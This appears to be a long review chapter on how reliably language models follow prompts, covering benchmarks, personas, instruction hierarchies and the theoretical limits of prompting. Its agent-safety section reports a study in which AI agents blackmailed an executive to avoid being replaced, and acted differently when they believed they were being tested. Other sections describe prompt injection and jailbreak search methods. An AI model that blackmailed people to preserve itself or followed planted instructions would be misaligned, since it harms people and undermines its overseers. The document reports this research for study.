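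A model told to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does so only some of the time. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this instruction on three models, including GPT-4o. It worked about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, and about 70% of the time for words whose meaning had changed (in 2010, "TikTok" was the sound of a clock). It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

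Better prompts help models keep to a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in a short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On the indirect questions, under strict scoring, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to bring up the later facts it was supposed to ignore.

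These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the first study and 57% in the second, which used a filtered version of the questions. Asai and colleagues also asked whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Their best prompt succeeded 89.5% of the time, against 72.0% for the basic instruction. But the correct answer under every cutoff was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

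A more demanding test is whether a model forecasts as badly as it would if it really didn't know the answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the answers became known before any model's training data ended, and the rest became known after every model's training data had ended. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

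Telling a model to ignore everything after 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in performance between the two sets. If it had worked perfectly, the model would have done equally well on both. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

The two sets might have differed in difficulty, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This makes leaked knowledge a much more likely explanation than difficulty.

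Models trained for step-by-step reasoning had larger gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. A cutoff instruction seems to control what a model mentions better than it controls what the model uses. In the first study, by contrast, the reasoning model did better. DeepSeek-R1 gave the older answer to 72% of the indirect questions, against 15% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But the two tasks differ. To choose between 2020 and 2021 for the Olympics, a model can work out that it should disregard the pandemic, and knowing about the pandemic helps it do so. To state an honest probability, it would have to keep that knowledge from affecting the number.

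### Requests that leave things out

An assistant usually treats a description of what is wanted as an instruction. No instruction covers everything, so the assistant has to fill in the rest.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, compared with those it states. In one example, a travel assistant's system prompt asks for a friendly tone and personal recommendations but doesn't specify whether to mention visas or warn about the weather, which a traveller might badly want to know. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, and they checked the output against all 20.

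In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%. Developers were not especially good at deciding what to include, since the models would have met 65.2% of the requirements from real prompts even if they had been left out.

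Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. When a developer released a new version of a model, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve this, because models follow long lists of instructions less reliably.

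The evidence account explains this pattern fairly well. In Bayesian terms, an explicit instruction is strong evidence and leaves little room for prior expectations. Where the prompt gives no instruction, behaviour depends on the prior, which in an assistant comes largely from post-training. A new version has a new prior, so the unstated behaviour changes most. The account needs one amendment for assistants, whose prompts are mainly evidence about what the user wants rather than about who wrote the document. An assistant can also respond to a gap in ways that have little to do with guessing an author. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which chat models responded to incomplete requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification.

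### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

Many system prompts begin with a line such as "You are an expert in mathematics". For an assistant, this line corresponds to the label on the texts about snake venom. If an assistant treated the line as evidence about the source, its answers should become more accurate, and a persona with a graduate education should do better than an uneducated one.

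*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested these expectations on nine open models and 27 tasks with checkable answers. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the persona, and often they made no difference. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the more responsive models, improved on 37% of tasks when the persona was an expert in the question's specific field. With very narrow experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. The persona's education and specialisation often had inconsistent or negligible effects.

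Details irrelevant to the task sometimes made models much less accurate. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure is for the most harmful name or colour they tried, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, a favourite colour should not affect how a model answers a mathematics problem at all.

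*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer pattern in six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematician persona it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, when there is only one.

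Personas did raise scores on tasks where manner matters, namely writing, role-play and extracting information into a set format. A mathematician persona may get an assistant to write like a mathematician without improving its arithmetic. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. That would fit Khalil and Mourad's finding that an instruction-tuned model recalled fewer facts than its base version, but neither result establishes the mechanism.

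The evidence account can explain why expert personas help so little. Post-training has already made competent answers the default, so the label adds almost no information. The account explains the losses less well. In the invented collection, even a label that impostors used freely made an expert author more likely, so it should have improved the average answer a little. The losses might arise because "You are an expert" appears in odd places in the training data, such as role-play forums, where the answers are poor. The effect of favourite colours could be explained the same way. But an explanation that can fit any result after the fact doesn't help a developer choose a persona, unless the developer also knows what text the model has seen after such phrases.

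Another result fits the account even less well. Two of the six models had learned to reason step by step by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona improved these two models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and it made little difference whether the persona was related to the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the added length of the prompt, which seems to trigger the long reasoning they had learned.

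Newer assistants may well be less easily distracted by irrelevant details, since neither study tested the leading models of 2026, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their remedies worked only in the largest models they tried. The clearest gain in either study came from a "Safety Monitor" persona, which works as an order. It raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests on JailbreakBench, a test of attempts to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. In the two models trained on R1's outputs, the refusal rate stayed at 0% with every persona. Their extra training had included no safety examples and had apparently erased the refusals they learned earlier, so the persona had nothing to strengthen.

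## How reliably do models obey written instructions?

Two readers may disagree about whether a model has obeyed an instruction to be funny or brief. Researchers who measure obedience therefore prefer instructions that a program can check, and many of them build on a test called IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which uses 25 types of instruction, such as using no commas, writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Each of its 541 prompts adds one or a few of these instructions to an ordinary task. Zhou and colleagues removed prompts whose instructions made no sense together.

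IFEval scores each answer strictly and loosely. For the strict score, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which sometimes fails an answer that followed the instruction. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the formatting marks then make a simple text comparison fail. For the loose score, the program also checks versions without the bold marks or without an opening line such as "Sure, here it is", and the answer passes if any version does. This can wrongly pass an overlong answer, because deleting a line can bring it under its word limit.

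Both scores are given as the share of instructions obeyed and as the share of prompts for which the model obeyed every instruction. In November 2023, GPT-4 obeyed 83.6% of the instructions under strict scoring, but it obeyed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts.

Using a language model as the judge is easier than writing a program to check each instruction, but it can produce much higher scores. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test with ten instructions per prompt in which an AI judge passed 65.7% of the answers as following every instruction, while a program passed 21.3%.

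### Many instructions at once

A model can obey nearly every instruction and still rarely produce an answer that obeys all of them. If it obeys each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, the chance that it obeys all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance drops quickly as the list grows:

| Obedience to each instruction | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
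| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

Real failures might cluster, in which case the table would be too pessimistic. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this by giving 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements at a time, drawn from 36 types, excluding combinations that no text could satisfy. Whether a model failed one requirement was only weakly related to whether it failed another, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most of this correlation came from requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every rule that refers to it.

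GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all of a prompt's requirements less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. These were hard requirements, though. One was to write a sentence that correctly reports its own length, and the models on average passed only 70.7% of prompts with a single requirement. The results therefore don't carry over directly to easier requests, such as a short, polite email in British spelling.

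Vasileva's pooled figures can also mislead. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If the requirements were independent, a 41% chance of meeting each one would give less than a 0.1% chance of meeting all eight. The average probably mixes models and requirements that differ a great deal, with a few strong models supplying most of the complete successes. Multiplying the rates only works for a single model whose rates are known.

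Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of long instruction lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, and counted how many appeared. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, included nearly all the words on lists of up to about 150 and then declined, while weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout omitted most of the words even on shorter lists. The models usually left a word out rather than using the wrong form of it. They favoured words near the top of the list most strongly when it had 150 to 200 words.

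Newer models do better on this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, describes a rerun in about May 2026. Three of the original models behaved much as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, though it dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Some failures no longer looked like forgetting, such as when Gemini 3.1 Pro, given very long lists, sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

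Arize concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files with confidence, but concedes that including required words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction. Keyword instructions are easier to follow than many others, because a model satisfies each one as soon as it writes the word, and including one keyword seldom makes it harder to include another. A limit on length or a rule about tone is harder because it applies to the whole answer.

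In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models a mix of 10 to 160 rules about required and forbidden words, word counts, paragraph counts, and exact openings and endings. By 80 rules, the share of perfect answers had fallen to zero for every model, including Claude Sonnet 5. As the table shows, a model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time, so Eliav's result is compatible with Arize's. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still leaves out about 50. The report is usually still good without them, but following all but one of a list of safety rules may not be good enough.

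Models sometimes fail to follow a list of instructions because the instructions contradict each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models on as many as 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each obeyed about 96% of instructions given one at a time. Given 20 at once, they obeyed 60%, 43% and 20% respectively. Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept contradictory combinations, reasoning that real prompts contain them too. But the pool included both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and a random draw of 20 from 22 contains both 82% of the time. Another instruction required the answer to be in JSON, a strict data format, and was incompatible with nine of the others. The decline therefore reflects contradictions in the lists as well as limits of the models.

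In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the one about JSON, which caused it to break four of the others. The output included no warning of this. Someone who tests only whether the JSON is valid would think the prompt worked.

Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list, grouping related instructions and noting which should take priority when two conflicted. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's obedience by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's own. Vasileva found that asking models to plan before writing did not help. Models could handle one or two more requirements when they were allowed to correct their answers or try up to five times. Retrying is a small-scale version of discarding failures, so it also needs a reliable way to check whether an answer meets the requirements.

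Real prompts for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, are already long enough for this to matter. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested fully obeyed fewer than 30% of these prompts. If failures were independent and the constraints equally hard, that model would have obeyed each constraint about 90% of the time.

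### Prohibitions

Models usually obey simple prohibitions in these tests. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o obeyed a ban on certain keywords 95% of the time and a ban on commas every time when it had no other instruction to follow. It included required keywords 98% of the time and produced a specified character count 62% of the time. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal, who gave models a second task to do while they followed formatting rules. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, but hardly fell for prohibitions.

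High scores for obeying prohibitions can be misleading. Most words are absent from most texts, so a model that ignored a ban on "accountability" would usually pass anyway. To find out whether the ban has any effect, a tester has to use a prompt that would otherwise make the word likely to appear.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests whether models obey restrictions in a system prompt when a user's requests conflict with them. A system prompt might forbid the word "example", and the user might then ask the model to say it, or innocently request "a couple of examples". Averaged over 32 model configurations, the models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time. Their average was lowest for restrictions on which tools they could use. These restrictions are among the rules in the benchmark that most resemble those a company would write to keep an agent out of trouble.

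### Losing track of a rule

Models obey a rule less often as a conversation gets longer. In Multi-IF, one of several tests of this that Kutomanov summarises, users added a requirement at the second and third turns while the earlier ones stayed in force. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707, and the models increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier in the same conversation. Some of that decline may come from the growing number of rules rather than the length of the conversation.

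SEQUOR, a test with conversations of 50 turns, separates the two better, because some of its conversations contain only one constraint. Accuracy on that constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 38%. If the user replaced a constraint halfway through, obedience returned to its initial level and then declined faster. (An AI judge scored these conversations, so the absolute levels deserve some caution.)

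In another test, MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while users introduced requirements along the way. The share of requirements they obeyed fell from 0.81 to 0.64. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, the share rose by an average of 22.3 points. Because these requirements were already in the prompt, much of the difficulty in that test came from finding them where they were scattered, rather than from following them.

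Kutomanov's own experiment left even less for the model to misunderstand. He gave GPT-4o mini passages of meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. Every rule was trivial, had one right result and was independent of the others. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and later ones can presumably follow more. But the result shows that a model can fail when given many rules at once, even if each is easy to understand.

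Vasileva looked for the same thing in ordinary writing. Her programs gave partial credit for near misses, so a 48-word answer scored about 0.96 against a target of 50, although it still failed. She treats high partial credit with frequent failure as a sign that a model understood a requirement but did not maintain it through the whole text. Performance on requirements with this pattern fell fastest as she added others, while those that called for a single yes-or-no decision were hardly affected. A near miss on word count could also mean that the model counts badly because it reads tokens rather than words, but that alone would not explain why the score gets worse when the prompt also asks for something else.

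### Conflicting instructions in one stream

Language models lack the barrier that software normally has between instructions and the material they apply to. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a title for a customer's email. The model receives the request and the email as one string of text, so if the email also contains a request, the model may act on that too. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in a document or web page that a model is likely to read.

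The markers around the system prompt are tokens whose meaning the model learned in post-training, so they do not enforce anything. Developers have tried to teach models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over text returned by tools. In 2024, OpenAI published rules for its models under which a developer's message should take precedence over a conflicting one from the user.

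Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models respect this ranking. They added six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five, to 100 ordinary writing tasks, with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Given a single instruction, the six models obeyed it 74.8–90.8% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system prompt's instruction in only 9.6–45.8% of answers, depending on the model. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's figure to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the best result in the study.

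A developer who puts a rule in the system prompt usually expects it to hold against users, and for these models the system prompt did not guarantee that. Siding with the user is reasonable, though, when the conflict is over style, such as the length of a blog post. A shop assistant whose manager prefers long explanations would still give a short one to a customer who asked. This is one reason not to read Geng and colleagues' figures as rates at which models would abandon a safety rule.

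Newer models do better, at least on other tests. The 84.6% in McCauley and colleagues' study is far above anything in *Control Illusion*, but McCauley's system prompts contain explicit restrictions rather than style preferences, so comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure progress. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across models. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output instead of from the user, average obedience to the higher-ranking instruction fell to 69.6%. Several models were better at resisting planted instructions to take unauthorised actions than ones to change the language or factual content of their answers.

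Such tests make it hard to tell why a model follows one instruction over another. A system prompt comes first, carries a special marker and reads like a policy, and any of these could matter. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately in 14 open-weight models. In one of their scenarios, instructions from up to five sources each require a different capitalization style in the same data file.

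Which of two conflicting lines a model followed depended heavily on their order and on whether they were in the same message. Models followed the first line 72–95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23–63% of the time when each had its own. Qwen 3 models tended to obey the later message, while the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to respect the ranking, mostly followed the developer's message.

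In tasks about using tools and writing files, models followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the system or developer message than when the same words were sent first as a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

Models also usually don't point out a conflict between instructions. Laddha and colleagues counted telltale phrases and found that at most 2.92% of the answers that followed one side mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. Geng and colleagues found acknowledgement rates between 0.1% and 20.3%. Users therefore generally have to notice for themselves that the model dropped an instruction.

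*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user when the user's instructions conflict with the system prompt, and that a simple classifier can predict from the model's internal states which instruction it will follow. Directly changing those states raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53% in four kinds of conflict. This shows that the model was able to follow the system prompt more often than it did. It doesn't show that the model recognised which instruction should take priority, because a signal can predict a choice without representing the rule for making it.

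### Wording, format and changes of model

Models can also respond to details of a prompt that no reader would consider part of the instruction. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. Eliav reports that accuracy on some models varied by up to 76 percentage points. With variation that large, a claim about what a model can do could depend on how the prompt was formatted.

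*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many older evaluations looked for an exact string in the answer or compared the probabilities that a model gave to a few fixed options. If a change of format led a model to express the right answer differently, the scorer could miss it. When the researchers had a language model judge the answers by their meaning, scores varied considerably less between prompts, and the ranking of the models became more stable.

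This is a good reply for questions of fact, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are equally correct, but it is weaker for instructions about form. If the prompt asks for one word, the second answer is wrong, and a lenient judge may hide the failure that matters. The gap between 65.7% and 21.3% in the test with ten instructions is a reason to worry about this.

Newer models are steadier but still react to rewording. Kutomanov cites a test by Dong and colleagues, who presented IFEval tasks in several close variants, some paraphrased and some with a distracting addition. A model got credit only if it solved all the variants of a task. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% compared with ordinary IFEval, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model that obeyed each variant 95% of the time and failed at random would pass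 five in a row only 77% of the time. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing the result with five attempts at the same prompt.

Eliav's experiment tests format more directly by presenting the same rules as a bulleted list, plain text, flowing prose and a table. No model did reliably better with bullets and headings, and one open model with 35 billion weights did reliably better with plain text. For four of the five models, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message mattered at least as much as their format, but the better place differed between models.

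Findings like these explain why prompts carry over poorly between models. A prompt's effect depends on what the model has learned to do after such text, so a trick that helps with one model may be useless or harmful with another. For example, Kutomanov cites a study in which GPT-4 favoured words near the start of a list and Llama-3-8B favoured words near the end. A developer who put the most important rule first for GPT-4 would have put it in the wrong place for Llama. Chat formats also differ between models. Qwen 3.5's format rejects a system message anywhere except at the beginning, so a prompt that repeats the system message later would not run.

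Hind and colleagues add that organisations which have tuned their prompts to one model may become reluctant to switch to another. They want a markup language that labels each part of a prompt as an instruction or as data. These labels could reduce confusion, but a model would still need training or outside enforcement to treat them as binding.

### Written safety rules for agents

Most of the failures described so far produce a bad document. An agent can send messages, change files and run programs, so when it disregards a rule, the result may be an action that nobody can undo. Developers write safety rules into agents' prompts for this reason, but an agent may misunderstand a rule, lose track of it, or break it despite understanding and remembering it.

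*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies, where they had harmless business goals and could read and send email on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Without a rule against blackmail, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

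The researchers then added explicit instructions, including one not to jeopardise human safety and one not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. Harmful acts became much less common but did not stop. The models probably did not misunderstand the instructions, which named the conduct in question, because they often wrote in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical. They were also less likely to lose track of the instructions than in a conversation of 50 turns, since the scenario was fairly short. The remaining explanation is that the models had the instructions available and did not comply with them.

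Anthropic built the experiment's scenarios to leave the models few other ways of reaching their goals, and had not seen such behaviour in actual use. The models may also have treated the scenarios as fiction. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model behaved badly only because it thought the scenario was fictional. It also means that tests may overstate how well a rule will hold elsewhere.

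The right fix depends on why an agent breaks a rule. If the agent misunderstands the rule, its developer can rewrite it or add an example, then test the rule alone to check the result. If the agent loses track of the rule, a shorter list or a reminder should help, as repeating the requirements did in MMMT-IF. Neither fix helps much when the agent breaks a clear rule that is already in its context. The developer then has to change the model's behavior, for instance through further training, or limit what it can do.

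Small failure rates add up over long tasks, as they do over long lists of instructions. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a particular rule at each step, independent of earlier steps. Over a task of 1,000 steps, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that risk is too high, a developer can keep the rule in the prompt and also withhold the permission the agent would need to break it. For example, an agent told not to make payments can also be denied access to the payment system, so that it can't make one even if it misreads the instruction.

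## Are there behaviours that no prompt can produce?

When a model does not follow an instruction, a different wording might have worked. A behaviour that no wording can produce would be a harder limit. Researchers study this limit using the reachable set, an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines such as aircraft.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models. In their setup, some text is already in place, such as the start of an encyclopedia sentence, and whoever controls the model can put a prompt of up to k tokens in front of it. An output is reachable if at least one such prompt makes the model produce it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs. The definition assumes that the software always picks the most probable token. Under ordinary sampling, every token has some probability,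 so every text would count as reachable, including texts that would never come up in practice.

Short prompts cannot produce every possible output, because there are far fewer short prompts than outputs. Falcon-7b, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁹⁶ outputs of twenty. Each prompt leads to one output, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁸ of these outputs. This hardly matters for single texts, because nearly all the unreachable ones are gibberish, and someone who wants a particular text can put it in a longer prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

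The shortage of prompts is more serious for a behaviour, which is a rule for responding to many different inputs. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) compare the number of prompts with the number of such rules in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V one-token prompts, but Vⱽ ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token input. With three tokens, there are 3 prompts and 27 rules, so one-token prompts can produce at most 3 of the 27 rules in any given network.

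### What an automated search can reach

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three open models from 2023. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make the model rank the actual next token first. They found such a prompt of ten tokens or fewer at least 97% of the time.

They then tried less natural targets. For each of 25 passages, they took the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely to come next, and found a prompt that worked for at least 85% of these passage-token pairs. This figure is pooled, so some tokens may have been much harder to reach than others. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Among the targets they did reach, a token's rank had little to do with how long the prompt needed to be, and four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make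 one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These percentages are lower limits, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. For prompts of four tokens or more, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient, a procedure that repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt, using calculations from the model's weights to guess which swaps will make the target more probable. Other researchers had devised it to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The procedure does not favour meaningful text, so the prompts it finds often read as nonsense, which Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allowed.

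The targets were also single tokens. Making "Yes" the top choice after a question is much easier than controlling a page of argument, in which each token the model writes affects the next. The study left longer outputs to future work.

### What a prompt can change inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers alternate with layers that process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens in the text. The weights, called the token's attention, add up to one.

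Suppose that "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad", 0.3 to "fresh" and 0.1 to itself. If someone adds a prompt that takes half of the attention, these figures become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "fresh", and no prompt can change that ratio within the layer. In symbols, let t be the layer's output for a token without the prompt, a the share of attention that the prompt takes, and v the vector that the prompt contributes. The new output is:

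(1 − a) × t + a × v

When the prompt is a single vector, the rest of the text affects a but not v. The prompt can therefore only shift the output in one fixed direction, by a larger or smaller amount.

Petrov and colleagues prove this for prefixes, which are more powerful than ordinary prompts. In an ordinary prompt, each token corresponds to a vector from a fixed list. A soft prompt consists of vectors that training chooses freely, so they need not match any token. A prefix goes further by inserting such vectors at every layer. Every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so text prompts cannot do anything that prefixes cannot.

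Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with a single attention layer to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it got 91% of the sequences right. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but the best prefix found by training gave 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

Prefixes did much better when the network already had the skill. Another small transformer learned from a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in the input showed which task was wanted, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. With the right prefix, it scored between 90% and 98% on each task. In a deeper network, a prefix produced a combination the network had never seen, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.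 But a prefix scored only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with a count of how often it appeared. In a related test, a small change to the weights with exactly as many adjustable numbers as the prefix reached 92% on this counting task.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can select and combine a model's skills but may be unable to add new ones. They also take the success of jailbreaks as a sign that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. However, the evidence for large models is indirect. The restriction on attention holds only within a layer. A prefix changes one layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can change how tokens attend to one another in that next layer. Petrov and colleagues say it is an open question whether the limits seen in their toy models apply to large pretrained ones. A modern assistant has been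 trained on so many tasks that few requests call for a wholly new skill. For example, it can sort a list in descending order if asked.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a stricter limit for transformers with one layer. Under mild conditions, they construct for any such network a task with two examples that the network cannot perform with a soft prompt of any length. Both inputs end in the same token, but the task requires a different output at that token for each input. The prompt pushes the token's output in the same direction for both inputs, and they choose the examples so that no single direction can correct both. In their tests, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, while fine-tuning brought it almost to zero.

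For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues prove a limit only under conditions that restrict the size of the prompt's vectors. Training may violate these conditions, since the vectors grew steadily larger when the researchers trained a soft prompt for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model.

Prompting is also limited by what a model expects before it reads the prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a 2025 paper, describes a network that learned to predict the tosses of coins that could have any bias. The researchers wanted to adapt it to a world with only two kinds of coin. If every coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, the ideal predictor starts at 50% and moves quickly towards one of those two figures. A series of tosses can lead the network to predict that a coin has a certain bias, but no series of tosses from one coin is evidence that only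 two kinds exist. The paper reports that soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its expectations.

### Networks that a prompt can program

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. The same paper by Wang and colleagues proves that some transformer can approximate every function in a broad class to any desired accuracy, with a suitable soft prompt for each. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head, one of the units in an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function if it has a suitable prefix. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one transformer of finite size has a prompt for every function that a computer can compute.

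These results are compatible with the limits because they concern different networks. The limits apply to an existing network, for which there is some task that no prompt can make it perform. The positive results show that a network can exist that performs any task in the class when given the right prompt, but only because it was designed to be controlled that way.

In an earlier construction by Petrov and colleagues, the soft prompt is a table of answers. Its first number encodes the reply to the first possible input, its second number encodes the reply to the second, and so on. The network finds the entry for its input and outputs the reply. The lookup always works the same way, so the network's attention never has to change. Petrov and colleagues point out that anyone who had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

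Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that even a single untrained attention layer, with random weights, can approximate any function in a broad class if it has the right soft prompt. The prompt makes the layer work like a standard statistical method that estimates a function's value at a point by averaging known values at nearby points. Random weights contain no information about the function, so that information has to come from the prompt. Theorems of this kind therefore provide little evidence about how well prompts bring out what a model has learned.

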